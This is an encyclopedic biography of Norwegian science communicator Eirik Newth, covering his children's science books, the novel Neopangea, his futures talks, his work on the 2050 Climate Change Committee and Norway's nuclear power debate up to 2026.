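# Eirik Newth, Norwegian science writer and technology commentator

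## Training in astrophysics and books for young readers

Eirik Newth (born 1964) is a Norwegian science communicator. He trained as an astrophysicist and has worked freelance since the early 1990s. He became known for his non-fiction for children and young people, and has also written a novel and newspaper columns and given lectures on the future. In 2021 the Norwegian government appointed him to the 2050 Climate Change Committee, an expert group on how Norway can become a low-emission society. His parents, Philip and Mette Newth, are children's authors.

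NITO, the Norwegian engineers' union, describes Newth as "utdannet astrofysiker" (trained as an astrophysicist), but adds that he has worked freelance for more than 30 years, so the phrase refers to his education rather than his later career. The description comes from an undated speaker profile, written in Norwegian to promote a talk, which begins by saying that Norwegian media tend to phone Newth when they need a nerd who can explain difficult things.

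Short biographies often call Newth an astrophysicist rather than "trained as an astrophysicist". The Swedish bookseller Campusbokhandeln calls him an astronomer in its description of *Stjärnorna* (2003), his children's book about the stars. Both words usually suggest a working researcher, but NITO mentions no research post or scientific publication, and names no university, degree or thesis. "Trained as an astrophysicist" is the safer description, although it relies on a text written to promote him.

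NITO doesn't give a start date for Newth's freelance career, but says he has been an author and lecturer for 33 years. Its profile also mentions his appointment to the climate committee in 2021 and his work since then. If the union wrote the profile in 2024 or 2025, his freelance career began in 1991 or 1992. That fits the publication of his early book *Se opp på vår egen stjernehimmel* ("Look Up at Our Own Starry Sky") in 1992, the year he turned 28. The profile doesn't explain why he chose writing over research.

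### The non-fiction books

Newth's first books were on subjects close to his own field. He followed the book on the night sky with *Sola – vår egen stjerne* ("The Sun: Our Own Star") in 1994.

Two Swedish editions show how he writes for beginners. Alfabeta published *Stjärnorna* ("The Stars") in April 2003 and *Solen* ("The Sun") that October, each 40 pages long. *Stjärnorna* is for readers aged seven to nine and covers what stars consist of and where in the constellations to find them. The bookseller Campusbokhandeln describes Newth's science books for children as simple and fun. According to its summary, *Solen* includes a little physics: the Sun is the nearest star, a huge glowing ball of gas, and some explosions on it are strong enough for people to notice on Earth. Newth connects this to things a child already knows, such as day and night, the seasons, and what plants and animals need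 to live. The book also covers old sun gods and gives advice on where to see a solar eclipse.

His best-known book, *Jakten på sannheten: Vitenskapens historie* (1996), or "The Search for Truth: The History of Science", is much more ambitious. It covers the whole history of science in 184 pages. "Jakten" literally means "the hunt", so the title presents science as a pursuit rather than a body of settled results. The subtitle is also broad, since the Norwegian word *vitenskap* can cover the humanities as well as the natural sciences. His earlier books had dealt with the sky and the Sun, so this was a large step away from astronomy.

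The book won Newth the Brage Prize for children's and young people's literature in 1996. The Norwegian Book Prize foundation has given the prize every autumn since 1992 to recently published Norwegian books in several categories. Although non-fiction has its own category, the foundation honoured this history of science in the children's category, which also covers fiction and picture books. The award is better evidence of Newth's standing as a children's writer than anything in a speaker profile. The union NITO gives the number of his books but mentions neither the prize nor the fact that he wrote many of them for children, perhaps because this seemed irrelevant to engineers booking a talk about the future.

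*Tallenes verden* ("The World of Numbers"), a book on mathematics, followed in 2002. Newth also wrote *Fremtiden* ("The Future"), a non-fiction book about what may happen to humanity over the next few thousand years. A reader who reviewed it on the private website hermiene.net called it excellent and compared it with *Counting the Eons*, Isaac Asimov's collection of science essays. According to this reader, Newth deals only briefly with the beginning and end of the universe and gives far more space to humanity and how it might survive or die out.

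The chapter on space lifts, which would run up to stations 36,000 kilometres above the ground, impressed the reviewer most. Satellites farther out take longer to orbit, and at about 36,000 kilometres one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth. A station at that height above the equator therefore stays over the same spot, and a cable could in principle connect it to the ground. No one has built such a lift, but readers need only school physics to understand the idea, which makes it good material for a popular book. The reviewer complained of many typos but forgave them because the book was so interesting. This is one enthusiast's opinion and is little evidence of how critics or teachers received the book.

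Newth returned to astronomy with *Den store boken om astronomi* (2009), "The Big Book of Astronomy", an illustrated volume of 248 pages from the Oslo publisher Gyldendal. It covers the solar system, the stars and space travel, and cost 399 kroner. A third printing followed in 2010, with a new ISBN for a book club, so the book evidently sold. Librarians file it under children's books and factual books. The catalogue entry lists more than thirty library branches, many of which do not serve children, including the University of Oslo's science library, the library of the Norwegian parliament and several colleges that train teachers. A college may well buy a children's book so that its students can learn to teach from it, so the list shows that the book was widely distributed but not that adults read it for themselves.

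### Translations and the number of books

NITO credits Newth with 25 books "translated into 21 languages". This probably means that the books between them have appeared in 21 languages, with a few popular titles accounting for most of the total. Read literally, the Norwegian sentence could also mean that all 25 have been translated.

Booksellers' records confirm translations into two of those languages, Swedish and Italian. Campusbokhandeln mentions a Swedish edition, *Planeterna* ("The Planets"), that came before *Stjärnorna* and *Solen*. In Italy, Salani published Newth's *Breve storia della scienza. La ricerca della verità* ("A Short History of Science: The Search for Truth") in 1998. The bookseller's entry does not name the Norwegian original, but the subject and subtitle suggest that it is *Jakten på sannheten*, with the title and subtitle reversed. If so, the prize-winning book was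 out in Italian within two years. The Italian volume has 343 pages, nearly twice as many as the Norwegian one, which could be due to smaller pages, larger type or added material.

The total of 25 depends partly on what counts as a book by Newth. Six non-fiction books have known Norwegian titles: the big astronomy book and those on the night sky, the Sun, the history of science, numbers, and the future. The novel *Neopangea* (2006) makes seven. *Planeterna* and *Stjärnorna* bring the number to nine, assuming neither is a Swedish version of a book already listed. *Solen* may be a translation of *Sola* (1994) or a separate, simpler book on the same subject. If it is separate, there are ten.

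The library catalogue Bibsok also credits Newth with adapting a handbook of astronomy to Norwegian conditions. Gyldendal first published the handbook as *Himmelrommet: astronomi for alle* ("The Heavens: Astronomy for Everyone"), and it later came out under another title. It contains detailed star charts and practical advice for observers, which can take real work to adapt because the visible stars and the hours of darkness depend on latitude. Since Newth adapted the handbook rather than writing it, it probably belongs in a full list of his publications but not in a count of the books he wrote.

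That makes nine to eleven titles, fewer than half of NITO's 25. The gap is only weak evidence against the union's number, because short bibliographies can easily omit thin books for small children, and some omit even *Fremtiden*. A career of more than thirty years is also long enough for 25 books. The figure of 21 languages is less well supported, since only two have been identified. Both numbers are best attributed to NITO.

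## Newspaper columns, blogging and talks about the future

Newth has also written for adults. According to a profile by the union NITO, he has been a regular columnist ("fast spaltist") for two of Norway's largest newspapers, the national tabloid VG and the Oslo daily Aftenposten, which has a more traditional readership. The profile gives no dates or subjects for the columns, but its wording ("has been") suggests that both had ended by the time NITO wrote it.

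There is even less evidence about Newth on radio and television. The union NITO says Norwegian media phone him when they need something explained, which suggests he is a guest or interviewee rather than a presenter, but NITO names no broadcaster or programme.

NITO makes the bolder claim that Newth was "blant de første i landet" (among the first in the country) to blog, podcast, buy e-books and use social media. Blogging dates from the late 1990s. Podcasting got its name in 2004, and Facebook and Twitter opened to the general public in 2006, so an early Norwegian user of these would have started in the mid-2000s, when Newth had already been freelance for more than ten years. Buying e-books early is useful experience for someone who explains technology for a living, but it is a smaller achievement than publishing his own.

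"Among the first" could mean the first dozen Norwegians or the first few thousand, and NITO gives no year for any of the four. Blog posts and podcast episodes are normally dated, so an archive could provide dates for those two, but buying an e-book leaves no public record.

### Talks about the future

According to NITO's profile, Newth has concentrated since 2005 mostly on the possibilities and challenges of the future in light of global megatrends (slow, worldwide changes such as those in population, climate and technology). He has given hundreds of talks on this theme to public and private sector clients. That number is plausible for a full-time freelancer, since 200 talks over some twenty years would be ten a year. It includes talks given up to the time the profile was written, and NITO doesn't say how many came before 2021.

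Newth kept writing books after 2005, the date NITO gives for the change. His big astronomy book came out four years later, and *Fremtiden* shows that he also wrote about the future for book readers. The change seems to have been in how he earned his living, with more of the work coming from organisations that wanted a speaker.

Megatrends appeal to people who give such talks because some of them are fairly predictable. Everyone who will be 67 or older in 2050 was born by the end of 1983, so statisticians can estimate the number of Norwegian pensioners that year without guessing at future births, although they still have to make assumptions about deaths and migration. Climate change is slow too, since much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Technology is harder to predict, because the price of a component may fall steadily for years without anyone being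 able to infer from it which products will succeed or how people will use them.

The English abstract for the talk that NITO advertised outlines how Newth gets from trends to advice. It starts with three "major drivers" of a turbulent future: politics, demographics and climate change. The talk then covers how these will affect people in the coming decades and "the best strategies to prepare and adapt". A single organisation can do both. For example, a local council that can't stop its population from ageing can train more nurses and build fewer schools.

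This abstract dates from after 2021, so it is only indirect evidence of what Newth told audiences in 2005 or 2015. Its list of drivers also differs from the megatrends in the profile by including politics and leaving out technology. Politics fits poorly with the other two drivers, because an election or a war can change its direction within months, whereas populations age over decades. Newth may have added it to the talks later, in response to the events of the 2020s. As is normal for an announcement, the abstract contains no figure or date that anyone could later check, so it can't be used to judge how good a forecaster Newth is.

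The 2022 speech *keynote megatrends vs foresight*, given at the annual conference of Dansk IT in Copenhagen, argued that it is necessary to be sceptical of megatrends and presented foresight as an alternative. Foresight usually means considering several possible futures and what would make sense in each, instead of extending one trend. A worldwide trend can look inevitable once it has a name, but it may have little bearing on a particular town or industry.

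The speech was not about Newth, and how far the objection applies to him depends on how he uses the trends. If he uses them to describe several possible outcomes, he is already close to foresight. It is unclear from the abstract whether he does. The phrase "how this will affect us" sounds like a single future, but he could easily describe more than one in an hour-long talk.

### *Neopangea*

In 2006, a year after the change that NITO describes, Cappelen published Newth's science fiction novel *Neopangea: En fremtidsfabel* ("Neopangea: A Future Fable"). The supercontinent Pangaea began to break up roughly 200 million years ago, and geologists expect the continents to join again in the distant future. The title may refer to that future supercontinent or to a united world much nearer our own time.

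The novel has 205 pages and five chapters, whose titles translate as "The Shadow Land", "Robi", "Necropolis", "The Time Smiths" and "The Paraverse". "Paraverse" is coined from "universe", perhaps to mean a world alongside this one. The titles don't reveal the plot, but they suggest freer invention than the space lifts in *Fremtiden*.

They don't show who the intended readers were either. Newth was known for children's books, and the genre would have strengthened that association. Tveit (2025), in *Undringslitteratur*, a study of recent Norwegian speculative fiction, argues that Norwegians tend to associate the term "science fiction" with Hollywood and with books for children and young adults. Publishers of such fiction for adults often avoid the term, usually saying it doesn't sell. Tveit is describing the 2020s market, and it's uncertain how far the same was true in 2006. Still, "a future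 fable" would have suited a publisher that wanted a subtitle to signal the genre without naming it.

The subtitle also has a Norwegian background. In 1967 the writers Jon Bing and Tor Åge Bringsværd proposed the word *fabelprosa* for fantastic literature, with the emphasis on making things up. Norwegian dictionaries now define it as fantastic literature in general. The writer Øyvind Myhre disliked the word because it suggested that the genre was only about fables. Newth's subtitle does suggest a fable, and fables normally have a moral, so he may have wanted the story to teach something, as his non-fiction does.

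According to Tveit, Norwegian science fiction from the 1960s to the 1980s was largely optimistic and influenced by the space age. More recent work is darker, with looser plots and fewer clear morals, and focuses more on natural landscapes than on gadgets and space. *Neopangea* came out between the older period and most of the fiction that interests Tveit, who finds no exact point when the older style gave way to the newer one. As a fable about the future, the book seems closer to the older tradition, although the chapter titles "Necropolis" and "The Shadow Land" suggest a darker tone.

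## The climate committee and work since 2021

On 13 August 2021, Erna Solberg's Conservative-led government appointed Newth to the 2050 Climate Change Committee (Klimautvalget 2050). Solberg lost the general election a month later, and the committee first met in October, around the time Jonas Gahr Støre's Labour–Centre coalition took office. The new government kept the committee and added a few points to its mandate.

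The committee's task was to review the choices Norway faces in becoming a low-emission society by 2050. The Climate Change Act defines this as greenhouse gas emissions 90–95% below the 1990 level. The 2050 Climate Change Committee's *The transition to low emissions* (2023), the English edition of the final report, describes this as a fall from about 50 million tonnes a year in 1990 to between 2.5 and 5 million in 2050. Some emissions, such as methane from cattle, are very hard to avoid and will make up most of what remains, so in practice almost all others must be eliminated. The mandate called for a path that was as cost-effective as possible but also protected biodiversity and the welfare state, with a deadline of 1 November 2023.

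Thirteen people signed the report. Seven of them worked at universities or research institutes, among them three professors and Kristin Halvorsen, a former finance minister who ran the climate research centre Cicero. The others included a municipal adviser, a director at the state agency Enova and the head of sustainability at an electronics retailer. The English edition lists Newth as a "Science Communicator". The launch slides, Klimautvalget 2050's *Omstilling til lavutslipp* (2023), list him as self-employed and name an employer for every other member except the chair, Martin Skancke.

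Under its mandate, the committee had to encourage broad public debate, which may help to explain why the government wanted a science communicator. The members held 18 meetings in two years, some combined with trips to Trondheim, Stavanger and the far north, where they visited the Sami Parliament. They held two open online meetings, a public event in Stavanger on oil policy and another in Oslo on who has power in Norwegian climate policy. With the United Nations Association of Norway, they also asked school pupils, who will be in their early forties in 2050, to write about life in a low-emission Norway, and printed several of the replies in the report. Newth had written for school-age readers since the early 1990s, but the committee doesn't credit the idea to him or any other member.

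### The report of October 2023

The committee delivered its unanimous report, NOU 2023: 25, on 27 October 2023. Skancke handed it to the climate minister, Andreas Bjelland Eriksen, in Stavanger, the centre of the Norwegian oil industry, according to *Klimautvalget*, Energi og Klima's news report on the launch. As a signatory, Newth shares responsibility for the whole text, but he may not agree with every sentence, because thirteen people can only agree on a long report if most of them compromise.

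The committee's main recommendation was that ministers and companies judge every decision they make now by whether it fits a country with almost no emissions in 2050. Its reason was path dependency. A road or factory built today shapes what people can do decades later, and a wrong investment makes the eventual change more abrupt. The committee left out a detailed plan for the whole period because too much about technology and prices is uncertain. Instead, it proposed that the government send the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, a new climate and energy plan every other year.

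The committee also recommended treating electricity, land and skilled labour as scarce. It advised against making low energy prices the main aim of energy policy, an unpopular proposal so soon after the high electricity prices of 2022. It wanted a binding plan for raising the carbon tax gradually, including after 2030.

The proposals on oil and gas went furthest. The committee asked the government to prepare a strategy for the final phase of Norwegian petroleum production, and to approve no new field developments until the strategy was complete. It also recommended permanently ending exploration that had no direct connection to existing infrastructure. The members were concerned about emissions, and also that the industry would use electricity and engineers that the rest of the country needs for the transition. The recommendations dealt mainly with new projects and would not have closed fields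 already in production.

They went directly against government policy. That autumn, the news site newsinenglish.no reported that the Labour–Centre coalition stood by its slogan "utvikle, ikke avvikle" (develop, not phase out). This was also the policy most favourable to the oil industry, since companies that cannot look for new fields will eventually run out of oil and gas to produce. The article contrasted it with the view of the United Nations and the International Energy Agency that the world already has more oil and gas than it can use if it is to meet its climate goals.

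Academics and specialists raised other objections, some of which Skancke (2024) answered in *En kostnadseffektiv klimapolitikk*, a note for the think tank Norsk klimastiftelse. His central argument is that a country that wants to remove only some of its emissions has to choose which cuts to make, while one that wants to remove nearly all of them mostly has to choose when. If there are ten equally large sources of emissions, a government that wants to halve the total can pick the five that are cheapest to cut. A government that wants to remove 90% has to cut nine of the ten, so ranking them by cost is useful mainly for deciding the order.

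The argument is a good one, but cost still matters in deciding when to make a cut. Waiting can be cheaper if a technology is improving quickly, but more expensive if a factory is about to buy equipment that will last for forty years. The law also complicates the argument. In the online version of the note, Energi og Klima's *En kostnadseffektiv klimapolitikk*, Skancke quotes a clause of the Climate Change Act that requires the authorities to consider Norway's part in the EU's emissions trading system when they judge whether it has met the target. A critic could take this to mean that Norwegian firms may pay for cuts elsewhere in Europe. The committee recommended instead that the 90–95% target should apply to emissions from Norwegian territory. The difference between the two readings should shrink with time, because the EU also aims to be climate neutral by 2050 and cheap cuts abroad will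 become harder to find.

According to Skancke, the members presented and discussed the report in various forums after its publication. The union NITO says Newth has spent much of his time since the appointment studying and discussing the green transition. It also describes sustainability, and the technologies it requires, as a special field of his. He had given more general talks on the future since 2005.

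### The talk on nuclear power

In the profile, the union gives nuclear power as its example of this special field and says it can contribute a lot to Norway's climate goals. It adds that small plants take up little space and compete with offshore wind on price, yet nuclear power loses to wind and solar and still meets broad opposition. The talk is meant to explain why, and what this means for nuclear power in Norway over the next few decades. The Norwegian word for the plants, *småkraftverk*, normally refers to small hydroelectric stations, but here it must mean small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely from factory-made standard parts. The claims about nuclear power come from NITO's summary, and Newth may well qualify them in front of an audience.

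The 2050 Climate Change Committee was less enthusiastic about nuclear power in the report that Newth signed. It accepted that nuclear power can supply large amounts of steady, almost emission-free electricity on relatively little land, and noted its important role in global scenarios from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. It weighed these advantages against the cost, the long construction time and the slow process of deciding where to put a plant and what to do with the spent fuel. No small modular reactor of the kind under discussion was in commercial operation. The committee also cited the Energy Commission, another government-appointed group, which had concluded that nuclear power was not a viable solution for Norway at present but that the country should follow developments abroad closely.

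The committee and the profile agree on land use. The comparison with offshore wind is harder to settle. The committee reproduced the energy regulator NVE's estimates of the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it produces. The figures below are in øre per kilowatt-hour (100 øre is one krone).

| Source of electricity | 2021 | 2030 (forecast) |
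|---|---:|---:|
| Onshore wind | 30 | 22 |
| Ground-mounted solar | 49 | 29 |
| Nuclear power | 66 | 66 |
| Offshore wind, fixed to the seabed | 69 | 51 |
| Offshore wind, floating | 117 | 68 |

The profile is right on the 2021 figures, which show nuclear power costing slightly less than fixed offshore wind and far less than floating turbines. NVE expected that by 2030 fixed turbines would be clearly cheaper than nuclear power and floating ones only slightly more expensive. The table also partly resolves the puzzle that the talk is meant to solve. Nuclear power can match offshore wind on cost and still lose to wind and solar, because turbines and panels on land cost much less than nuclear power or offshore wind.

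NVE's nuclear estimate may be too low for a country that has never had a nuclear power station. In an analysis published by the employers' federation NHO (2023), the consultancy Rystad Energy estimated that power from a Norwegian plant with three small 300-megawatt reactors would cost 1–2 kroner per kilowatt-hour, against 0.5–0.8 for offshore wind. Rystad didn't expect such a plant to be running until around 2050, and thought nobody would know enough to judge the cost and potential of small reactors until the mid-2030s. On these estimates the profile's claim about price is wrong, although most of the reactors and wind farms they cover don't exist yet.

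### Norwegian policy on nuclear power

The government has since commissioned a much fuller study of nuclear power, appointing a Nuclear Power Committee (Kjernekraftutvalget) in June 2024. This was the first official assessment of nuclear power as an option for Norway since 1978, according to the English summary on regjeringen.no, the government's website. Halvorsen, who chaired the committee, and Lars Petter Maltby had both served on the 2050 committee. Newth is not among the twelve members who signed its report, *Kjernekraft i Norge?*, published on 8 April 2026.

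That committee was also unanimous. In its press release, Kjernekraftutvalget (2026) advised Norway against starting to become a nuclear power country now. It put the cost of nuclear electricity at two to four times the expected market price, and calculated that investment costs would have to fall by 70–80% before a plant could cover its costs. NITO's profile used a different test, comparing nuclear power with offshore wind. Nuclear power could cost more than the market price and still be no worse than offshore wind if offshore wind also needs subsidies.

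The timetable is a bigger problem for the claim that nuclear power can do much for Norway's climate goals. Halvorsen's committee estimated that a country new to nuclear power needs at least 20 years to introduce it, so Norway would have none before the mid-2040s. The committee concluded that nuclear power could do little towards the 2050 targets. Norway would have to build other sources in the meantime, and the prospect of reactors might make investors less willing to pay for them. The profile's claim is more plausible if "climate goals" includes keeping emissions low after 2050, when the committee thought nuclear power might be useful.

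The committee also doubted that small reactors would allow Norway to start small. A country with nuclear power needs regulators, trained staff and a place to store spent fuel safely for 100,000 years, and these are expensive even if the country has only a few reactors. Swedish investors have put the minimum size of a new or expanded programme at about 4 gigawatts. That is more than a dozen reactors of the size Rystad priced, and would produce about a fifth as much electricity as Norway generates today. Norway's hydropower already provides the steady supply that makes nuclear power attractive elsewhere.

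Still, the committee did not rule out nuclear power. It recommended a project to build expertise, so that Norway could decide faster and on better information if costs fall. NVE, the regulator, took a similar view in June 2026. Valle (2026) reported in *Om de bygger i Sverige eller Finland, drypper fordelene på oss også* that NVE did not advise against nuclear power but thought Norway might gain more by waiting. According to the headline, some of the benefits will reach Norway anyway if Sweden or Finland builds nuclear plants.

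Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sikter mot kjernekraftmelding i 2028* reports that the Storting asked the government in May 2026 for a white paper on nuclear power, and that the energy minister, Terje Aasland, later said he aimed to present it as early as possible in 2028. Aasland preferred taking the necessary time to rushing. Sagmoen (2026) reports in *Kommunene vil ha fortgang i kjernekraftutviklingen* that a number of municipalities wanted the government to start work quickly despite the committee's advice.

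This makes "broad opposition" look dated, at least as a description of the public. A chapter on nuclear power from the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences, NTVA, cites an undated poll by the firm Opinion in which 51% agreed that Norway should build nuclear power and 37% disagreed, which makes opponents a large minority. In *Møter betydelig motstand*, an opinion piece from August 2026, Kraft (2026) writes that leading decision-makers strongly support onshore wind and have long rejected nuclear power, while the public leans almost the opposite way. If Kraft is right, a talk on why nuclear power has made so little progress in Norway should focus more on costs and politicians than on public fear.

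### Other technology and present roles

NITO's profile does not mention artificial intelligence, and no dated statement by Newth on the subject since 2021 has been found, though there may be some on his website or in newspaper archives.

Newth no longer sits on the climate committee, which was temporary. The Ministry of Climate and Environment's page on it, *Klimautvalet 2050*, covers only the mandate and the delivery of the report in October 2023. There is no evidence that Newth is involved in the Transition Commission, which the government appointed in March 2026.

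Only Newth's freelance work as an author and lecturer remains. No source clearly dated 2025 or 2026 confirms that he still gives the nuclear talk or shows that he has a new post or employer.
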